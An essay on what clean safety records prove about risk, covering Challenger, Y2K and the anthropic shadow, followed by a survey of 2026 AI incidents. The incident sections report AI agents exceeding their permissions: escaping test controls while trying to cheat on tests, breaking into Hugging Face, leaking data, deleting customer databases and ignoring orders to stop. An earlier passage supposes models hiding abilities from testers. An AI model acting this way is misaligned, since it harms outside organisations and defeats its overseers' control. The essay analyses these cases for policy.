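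Suppose scientists issue 1,000 serious warnings about new technologies over a century, and 50 prove right. One historian writes a book about 20 of those 50, and another writes about 20 of the other 950. Depending on which book they read, people will think such warnings are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. To find the true figure of 5 percent, a researcher would have to list the warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, then follow up each one.

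Even the true rate of false alarms would not settle when to act, because the decision also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. In the worked example, an early review is justified if a warning has at least a 0.5 percent chance of being true, so a government should review early even though 19 out of 20 warnings are false. If the review involved a year's moratorium, the threshold would rise to just above 5 percent, and the same warnings would not quite justify it. A long list of false alarms is therefore a good argument only against burdensome precautions.

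Memorable cases also distort estimates of how well late action works. Disasters become famous partly because nobody stopped them in time, while few people remember a fault that a company noticed and repaired within a week. A legislature that learned only from famous disasters would underestimate what it could still do after a warning, and would regulate too early. Studying only notorious over-regulation would lead it to expect every rule to be as hard to remove as the saccharin label, although the NIH began loosening its recombinant DNA rules within about three years.

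## What a record without incidents shows

Years without an incident are evidence that a technology is safe only to the extent that a dangerous technology would have been unlikely to go that long without one. Some people treat such a record as proof of safety, and others dismiss it on the grounds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but neither view is right in general.

### How often a dangerous system leaves a clean record

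Suppose an AI system is either safe, meaning it never causes a particular kind of harm, or dangerous, meaning it has a chance *h* of causing that harm in any given month. If the harm occurs, there is a chance *d* that somebody records it and traces it to the system. The chance of a recorded incident from a dangerous system in a given month is therefore *hd*. If the months are independent, the chance that its record is still clean after *n* months is (1 − *hd*)ⁿ.

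A safe system will always have a clean record, as long as nobody blames it for something it didn't do. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is therefore 1/(1 − *hd*)ⁿ. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, an observer who sees a clean record multiplies the odds of safety by this ratio.

A regulator might start with a 20 percent probability that a system is dangerous, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. Suppose a dangerous system would cause harm in 1 percent of months, and people would record and trace half of those harms. After a year, a dangerous system would still have a 0.995¹², or about 94 percent, chance of a clean record. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 1.06, so a clean year lowers the probability of danger only from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

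Now suppose a dangerous system would cause harm in 20 percent of months, and somebody would record every case. Its chance of a clean year is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. The likelihood ratio is nearly 15, and the probability of danger falls to about 2 percent.

| Harm if the system is dangerous | *h* per month | *d* | Months | Chance of a clean record | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
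| Rare, half recorded | 1% | 0.5 | 12 | 94% | 19% |
| Frequent, always recorded | 20% | 1 | 12 | 7% | 2% |
| Frequent, seldom recorded | 20% | 0.05 | 12 | 89% | 18% |
| Rare, always recorded | 1% | 1 | 120 | 30% | 7% |

The strength of a clean record as evidence of safety depends on the product *nhd*, the number of recorded harms that people should expect from a dangerous system. The record is strong evidence if *nhd* is two or more, but almost no evidence if it is far below one, as in the first and third rows. A clean year is good evidence that a popular chatbot doesn't regularly insult its users, because millions of people would notice. It is poor evidence about bias in hiring software, because *d* is low, and about an AI-assisted epidemic, which people would certainly notice but which might not happen for decades even if the danger were real.

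People will disagree about the starting figure of 20 percent. Someone who started at 80 percent would drop only to 79 percent after the first record in the table, but to 22 percent after the second. Everyone who accepts the figures for *h* and *d* gets the same likelihood ratio, so people who disagree about how dangerous a system is can still agree on how strongly a clean year counts as evidence.

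The probability that a system is dangerous also differs from the chance that it will cause harm in the coming year. The clean year lowers the chance of harm from 2.3 percent to 2.2 percent in the first case, and from about 19 percent to 1.6 percent in the second. Both remain above the 0.5 percent at which early review became worthwhile in the earlier example, so even strong evidence of safety may not justify giving up an inexpensive review of a very serious danger.

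### The rule of three and the space shuttle

Often nobody can estimate *h*, but statisticians can still work out how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. In a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave a simple rule. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its chance per trial is at most about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If *p* is the chance of the event per trial, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

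*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 3 percent, but can't rule out a rate of 2 percent.

The American space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger was destroyed in January 1986. (The nine launches that Casper and colleagues mention were those of Challenger alone.) The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of such a loss at 12.5 percent per flight. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule only for more than 30 trials. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposes 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is more accurate for short records and gives 11.7 percent. So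 the clean record was compatible with losing a shuttle on about one flight in nine.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the engineers were right, 24 successful flights in a row had a probability of 79 percent. If the managers were right, the probability was almost 100 percent. The likelihood ratio was less than 1.3, so the flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers', even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand. One failure was much stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate, because a failure on any given flight was 1,000 times more probable if they were right. To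 support the managers' estimate with successful flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 of them, or one a day for more than 800 years.

The managers could fairly have objected to treating 11.7 percent as a best estimate, because it is an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits to be cautious may go wrong when they put the numbers into further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose each of a machine's ten parts passes 100 tests. The rule gives each part a limit of 3 percent, which suggests that the whole machine could fail about 26 percent of the time. If the whole machine had instead been run 100 times without a failure, its limit would have been 3 percent.

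It is better to start from everything already known. For the shuttle, this included nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Each shuttle had two such rockets. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate per rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

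The 24 flights had also produced warnings. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, but on some flights the gas had eroded the seals or leaked past them. Before Challenger's last launch, officials noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. A bridge's design has failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, even if the bridge is still standing.

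NASA also kept part of its record clean by defining failure narrowly. Many of the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines had cracked. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counts a cracked blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. An AI register would have the same fault if it left out stolen weights and failed controls until somebody got hurt.

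Near misses can make a short record informative. Suppose the dangerous system in the first row of the table would also produce a near miss in 10 percent of months, and people recorded half of them. A year without a recorded near miss would lower the probability that the system is dangerous to about 12 percent, compared with 19 percent when people look only for harm. If developers had to report every near miss and did so, the probability would fall to about 7 percent.

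### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard than the shuttle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most commonly quoted requirement as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They do not think this is excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

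Testers can use the time software has run without a failure to estimate how long it will continue to do so. If they start with no information about the failure rate and then see *t* failure-free hours, the chance of at least another *s* failure-free hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10 percent. For even odds of a billion more, they would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

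Assuming complete ignorance is harsh, since engineers nearly always know something about their product. Littlewood and Strigini answer that most of the confidence must then come from this knowledge. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing, they must believe something close to that before they start.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

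Programmers also cannot solve the problem by correcting each fault they find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

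Testing is feasible when a system rarely has to act and testers can run it quickly. If the same system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate would fall to 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually need longer for each input, so few real systems would be this easy to test.

Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them. A bridge engineer can be confident sooner by designing the bridge to carry far more than its expected load. Programmers have no comparable measure of load, because a rare combination of ordinary inputs can make software fail.

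According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, but still highly recommends such testing for the most critical software. That is reasonable, because testing works well for modest targets. If a model passes 3,000 representative tests, its developer can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A popular model may also accumulate use far faster than an airliner. Three billion conversations without a particular error would support an error rate below one in a billion, provided somebody would have noticed the error.

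When the danger comes from a few users, the relevant count is their attempts to cause harm, not all conversations. If only ten people a year try to make a pathogen with a model's help, as in the earlier example, a year without an attack is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent per attempt.

### New models and new uses

The formula for a clean record assumes that *h* stays the same throughout. Each time a developer replaces a frontier model, the record starts again for any danger that depends on a new ability. GPT-2's years of use, which Casado cited, are therefore weak evidence about the risk from a model that could coach someone through laboratory work.

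A developer might reply that its earlier models were all safe and that it built the new one the same way. Littlewood and Strigini examined this argument too. Someone who starts with no idea how often a development method succeeds, and then sees it produce *n* good products out of *n*, should expect the next one to be good with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models, this is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Littlewood and Strigini thought even that was probably optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

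The record of one version of a system is better evidence about the next version when little has changed between them. Engineers build trust in many machines by redesigning one weak part at a time and testing it. An update that corrects a chatbot's arithmetic probably leaves most of the chatbot's record relevant, but it can also introduce a new fault whose severity nobody can predict.

A model can also become more dangerous without changing. Reliability depends on where and how people use a program, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A model that has spent two years as a writing assistant without an incident has no record as an agent that moves money between bank accounts. Its users may also change, and if someone publishes a way around its safeguards, *h* may rise above its level in any month of the record.

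### The Year 2000 problem

A clean record may also be the result of precautions. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on preparations, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that people who had dismissed the danger then claimed they had been right, while people who had supported the repairs took credit for preventing a disaster.

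The quiet day could not settle the dispute, because both sides should have expected it. Suppose the danger was real but the repairs gave the world a 90 percent chance of avoiding serious trouble. If there was no danger, the chance was 100 percent, so a quiet day was only about 1.1 times as likely without the danger as with it. People sometimes use the term "prevention paradox" for the way a precaution leaves less evidence that anybody needed it the better it works.

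Official reviews did little to resolve the question. In *Y2K Aftermath*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the effort justified, mainly because research and testimony before the date had convinced it that the threat was real. It also reported that computer chips built into other equipment failed much less often than experts had predicted. A House subcommittee concluded that the federal government had not wasted the more than $8 billion it spent. As Computerworld's *Congress: Fed Y2K Spending Was Justified* (2000) pointed out, the subcommittee had not checked for waste. It reasoned that private companies had spent heavily too, but they could also have overspent.

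Quiggin looked at organizations that had not finished their repairs. Many had begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, and he wrote in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that none of them had serious problems. Many countries and businesses had ignored the problem altogether and had no more trouble than usual. If unrepaired computers were dangerous, those countries might have had only a 10 percent chance of avoiding unusual trouble, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10 against the danger. In the journal article *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin had concluded that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

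Defenders of the spending had a partial answer. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures, as Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. In the formula, these arguments mean that *h* was lower in those countries and *d* was less than 1. If these differences raised the chance of an apparently quiet day from 10 to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5.

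Quiggin's evidence is still better than the committees' because he had a comparison. It suggests that governments could have spent less, especially once the new financial years had begun without trouble. But a change of financial year mainly tests accounting software, not the controls of a power station. The organizations with the most dangerous faults were also probably the most likely to repair them, so the experience of those that did nothing is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had done nothing.

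The same difficulty arises if a developer filters a model's answers about pathogens and no attack follows. Researchers can get a comparison by testing the model without the filter, or by tracking a similar model released without one. Lazar had no such comparison when he credited early research with limiting the harm from discriminatory machine learning.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

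Human extinction would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore underestimate the chance of such disasters. "Anthropic" here refers to the effects of being an observer, not to the AI company.

In the simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues, a giant volcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting during a certain period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, on average, 50 would have no eruption and five would have one that people survive. Of the 55 worlds that still have people, only five, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took this as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. They conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically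 based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They focus mainly on natural dangers such as asteroids, though they list AI among the possible human-made threats.

On this view, survivors always find a record without extinction, whether the danger was large or small. The likelihood ratio is 1, so they learn nothing about the size of the danger from having survived.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. He imagines a Martian who observes the Earth and faces no danger herself. Suppose she thinks the Earth's chance of extinction per century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. Life would have a 97 percent chance of lasting three centuries at the lower rate, but only a 12.5 percent chance at the higher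 one. If it does last, she should lower her probability for the higher rate from 50 to about 11 percent. The people on Earth know everything relevant that she knows, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same conclusion.

Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to a confusion about what the survivors are trying to find out. If they already knew that the chance of an eruption was 50 percent, they should expect to find unusually few eruptions in their past. But they know how many eruptions there were and want to find the chance. Their survival is evidence that the chance is low. However, surviving worlds tend to have had fewer eruptions than the chance would predict, which is a reason to estimate a chance higher than the observed frequency. Thomas shows that these effects cancel out, so over a long history the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the chance.

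Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow owes much of its appeal to a misleading comparison with a fishing net. An angler whose net has six-inch holes, and who catches only fish longer than that, learns little about shorter fish, because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond. But if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that it had no small fish. Likewise, the existence of people today is connected with how dangerous the past was.

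If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for roughly 200,000 years is strong evidence about natural dangers. It supports an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. His argument is persuasive because it is hard to see why living on Earth instead of Mars should change what the same history shows. He acknowledges that one step is controversial. Some philosophers think people should start by imagining that they do not know who they are, in which case the number of people in each possible world can affect the answer.

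This dispute matters little for frontier AI. If AI had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have a 97 percent chance of surviving the first three years, so even on Thomas's view, surviving them would offer little reassurance. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave plenty of observers, so the anthropic shadow would not keep it out of the record.

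### Which observations should lower concern

A sceptic may object that nobody could ever refute a claim of danger defended in this way, because its defenders could treat any harm as confirmation and explain the absence of harm by saying that people failed to record it, that precautions worked, or that the disaster is still to come.

By Bayes' theorem, if an incident would raise the probability of danger, a period without one must lower it, at least slightly. The size of the change depends on how often harm would be expected and how likely others are to notice it, so people who issue warnings should state their estimates of both in advance.

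Suppose someone is sure that a system is dangerous and thinks monthly harm rates of 20 percent and 1 percent are equally likely. If every harm would come to light, they should put the chance of at least one harm within a year at about 52 percent. After a year without harm, the higher rate is much less plausible, and the chance of harm in the following year falls to about 17 percent. Moving towards the lower rate is legitimate, but anyone who does so and is as worried as before has ignored the evidence.

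When *h* is low, a good test can be more informative than a year of waiting. Independent testers could repeat the earlier comparison between a model and a search engine, but switch off the model's safeguards and have the novices do laboratory work on a harmless substitute for a pathogen instead of writing a plan. Suppose the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the testers found no danger, the probability of danger would fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent. But if the model could recognize the test and hide its ability, reducing the chance of detection to 40 percent, the same result would lower the probability only to about 14 percent.

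Concern should also fall if auditors search developers' logs and find very few near misses, nearly all of which the companies had reported. That would show that *d* is high, which makes the clean record more informative. It would also be reassuring if models with the same skills had been available without safeguards for years, and investigators found that people who tried to misuse them got no further than they would have with a search engine.

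The mouse experiments on recombinant DNA gave the National Institutes of Health direct evidence about the risk, so it did not have to rely on the absence of an epidemic when it relaxed its rules.

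## What has and has not been documented about frontier AI

A lack of recorded harm is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the harm and recorded it. The three main records for frontier AI are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's news monitor, and developers' disclosures about their own systems. As of late 2026, they contain many reports of fraud and sexual abuse and a growing number of cases in which AI agents acted without permission on other people's computers, but no attack in which a frontier model helped someone kill thousands of people.

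### Who keeps the record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press reports about AI mishaps. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political manipulation (25), errors in legal and other formal records, such as invented citations (19), and problems with robots and self-driving vehicles (18). Twelve entries concerned sexual images, and eleven concerned AI agents or cyberattacks.

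The OECD counts more events with less human checking. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it expects to catch only some of what happens. In September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, many of which harmed nobody. One entry is an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage and disinformation. The software labelled it a hazard because the harm was plausible.

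Both collections depend on journalists, who seldom learn what happens inside an AI company. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database, and in an older version only 2 percent of them concerned a system that its developer had not yet deployed. Most of the agent cases of 2026 happened during training or testing, and the public heard about them because a victim, an outside researcher or the developer disclosed them.

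On 16 September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy for publishing such cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. "Misalignment" means a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The policy is voluntary, so the company still decides what outsiders learn.

### Why the totals are not rates

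Calculating a rate of harm requires counting both the harms and the uses of AI. The registers have an incomplete count of harms and no count of uses. Suppose AI causes 1,000 cases of some harm every year. If journalists report 5 percent of them one year and 10 percent the next, the number in the register doubles even though the actual number of cases has not changed.

Whether AI incidents appear to be rising also depends on how they are measured. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news has grown faster than incidents, and neither figure shows whether using AI has become more dangerous.

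Each entry counts once, though entries vary widely in size. One of Atherton's 148 entries concerns a single fake nude image of a Texas student, while another concerns a man accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. A third covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake.

Fourteen of the 25 entries on political manipulation concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he searched the local press after reports of fakes around Kosovo's election, then worked backward through older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency, but they suggest that the database may be missing many cases in countries where nobody has made a similar search.

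Some incidents are also added years after they happened. The 148 entries include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years keep changing, so the latest year's total tends to be too low at first. For all these reasons, the increase from the 108 entries that Atherton reported for the three months to January 2026 is weak evidence of a trend.

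The OECD's total has different flaws. It may count a long-running story several times, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The methodology page also gives two different averages for new incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, which would mean roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

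Some harms are much more likely than others to be missing from incident records. Victims of AI-generated sexual images may be too ashamed to report them, and newspapers lose interest in voice-cloning scams once they become common. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the OECD's data into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a smaller share of the coverage over time. Those harms may have become rarer, or journalists may have got used to them.

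### Fraud and sexual images

Even without a rate, people are clearly using AI for fraud and fake sexual images on a large scale. In the older version of the MIT tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in their category. Atherton's list includes a cryptocurrency scam of nearly $1 million that targeted an elderly person in Ontario with a fake video of Canada's prime minister, and scam networks that reportedly used an AI-powered platform and took in $75 million. It also includes cases of fake nude or pornographic images of students at schools in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites that distributed AI-generated pornography of celebrities, according to the OECD's monitor.

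These harms don't automatically justify reviewing frontier models, because swindlers can clone voices and teenagers can fake nude images with small, cheap programs that a computing-power threshold would not cover. Some entries do involve leading developers' products. Google alleges that a criminal group used its Gemini model to build fraudulent websites, and a Pennsylvania man allegedly made child sexual abuse material with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The registers also do not measure marginal risk. Impersonation scams are older than AI, and a list of cases doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

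### AI agents on other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to attack anybody. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, largely because they were trying to cheat on the test.

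Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and had not affected other customers' public models or data. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. California alleges that the response occupied Hugging Face's whole security team for two weeks, according to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*.

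OpenAI stopped the tests, isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, although OpenAI says it was for internal research only. That difference affects what kind of law would have applied to the model.

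Other developers had similar cases. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, and that code from one model had run on 15 outside systems. A few days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorized actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during security evaluations. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

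OpenAI reviewed its records and by 26 September had notified more than 100 organizations. *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* (Zahn) reports that four were Australian government bodies, including Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that agents accessed foreign government databases holding health information. An agent could access such a database without reading a patient's file, but if it did read one, the patient has lost some privacy even if nobody ever misuses the information.

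Agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and its operators had to temporarily stop accepting new users. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) nevertheless describes Hugging Face as the most severe case OpenAI had found by early October, when it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

Agents have also caused damage in ordinary use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that an OpenAI product deleted customers' files and entire working databases without their consent. In February an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta director who works on AI alignment and ignored her orders to stop.

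How many cases there have been depends on what people count:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Reports that OpenAI published with its new policy on 16 September |
| 27 | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public by mid-November, according to California's complaint (IBTimes UK) |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during testing that OpenAI admitted to California's investigators, according to the same complaint |
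| More than 100 | Organizations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September (Zahn) |
| Tens of thousands | Security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining in September |

The last figure comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. A loss of control may mean only that an agent reached the internet during a test when it should not have, so none of these figures is a count of successful attacks.

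California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company had found. No court has tested the allegations. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. If a court treated 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. That is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, so the order is more likely to affect how it runs tests.

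### How long disclosure took

In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had used the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. It connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only because Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

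OpenAI was slower to disclose that its agents had written to outside websites. On 4 September outside researchers revealed about 17,000 such posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the posts fitted neither category. The earliest of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in July had occurred at least three months before the disclosure.

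These delays show that the absence of public reports proved little about how agents behaved in tests. OpenAI agents had been escaping their test environments since May 2026, but in June someone could still have argued that none was publicly known to have done so. If California's figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the cases by November.

Counting disclosures can also mislead people about which company is most dangerous. OpenAI published a detailed and embarrassing account, including some of the agents' messages to one another. A developer that never searched its logs would have nothing to report and would look safer.

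### Incidents, near misses or test artefacts

The attack on Hugging Face is a documented case of harm from computer intrusion. AI agents entered the company's systems without permission and took private data, and its staff lost two weeks of work. Reviewing how developers contain their agents is therefore no longer pre-emptive for this kind of harm. But the damage was modest, and an opponent of regulation could reasonably say that it would not justify an expensive programme.

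For graver harms, such as a lasting loss of control, the attack was at most a near miss. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She noted that the agents had not tried hard to hide, and she doubted that people would get such a clear warning next time.

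If someone put the chance that AI agents could permanently escape human control at 5 percent before July, and a breakout like July's is three times as likely if that danger is real as if it is not, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Cotra might think the breakout is much more than three times as likely. A sceptic could say that careless companies would have had breakouts whether or not the danger is real, and that OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it looked. Even the sceptic has a reason to want outsiders to see the logs, since the disagreement is partly about how close the agents came to escaping permanently.

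OpenAI's own threshold did not settle the question either. Fortune reported in July that one expert thought the model had reached the company's "critical" level of risk on a plain reading, but that the wording was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about it.

There is also good evidence that the behaviour was partly an artefact of the test. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later ran a similar test with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. On this reading, the attack is weak evidence of what a customer's agent will do.

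But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and an experiment can endanger outsiders even if the resulting product is safe. The explanation also does not cover every case. The deleted databases belonged to customers. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

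Anyone who accepts the artefact reading should therefore want early review of tests and training, and would have less reason to delay products. A review triggered only by a request to release a model would have missed the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was never going on sale. The precaution would also have taken fairly little extra work, since OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

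### What nobody has documented

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No incident in Atherton's latest list and none of the agent cases comes near that scale.

Some cases on the list involve deaths, including a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped the gunman plan, and several suicides after conversations with chatbots or, in one case, a fake video. It is hard to establish whether any of these deaths would have happened without AI. A gunman can find advice on weapons elsewhere, so even with a complete log of his conversations, investigators could not tell what he would have done without them.

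The hardest case to classify is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly involved. If investigators confirm that the system contributed, AI has already contributed to a mass killing. That would be strong evidence for controlling military targeting software, but it would not show that a general-purpose model can give an amateur the means to start an epidemic, the harm that SB 1047's supporters and opponents mostly argued about.

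No lasting loss of control has been documented either. The agents at OpenAI worked for days without the company's knowledge, but they stopped when staff shut down the tests, so the loss of control was temporary. The more than 80 losses of control that California counts were also temporary.

### A biology trial that found no benefit

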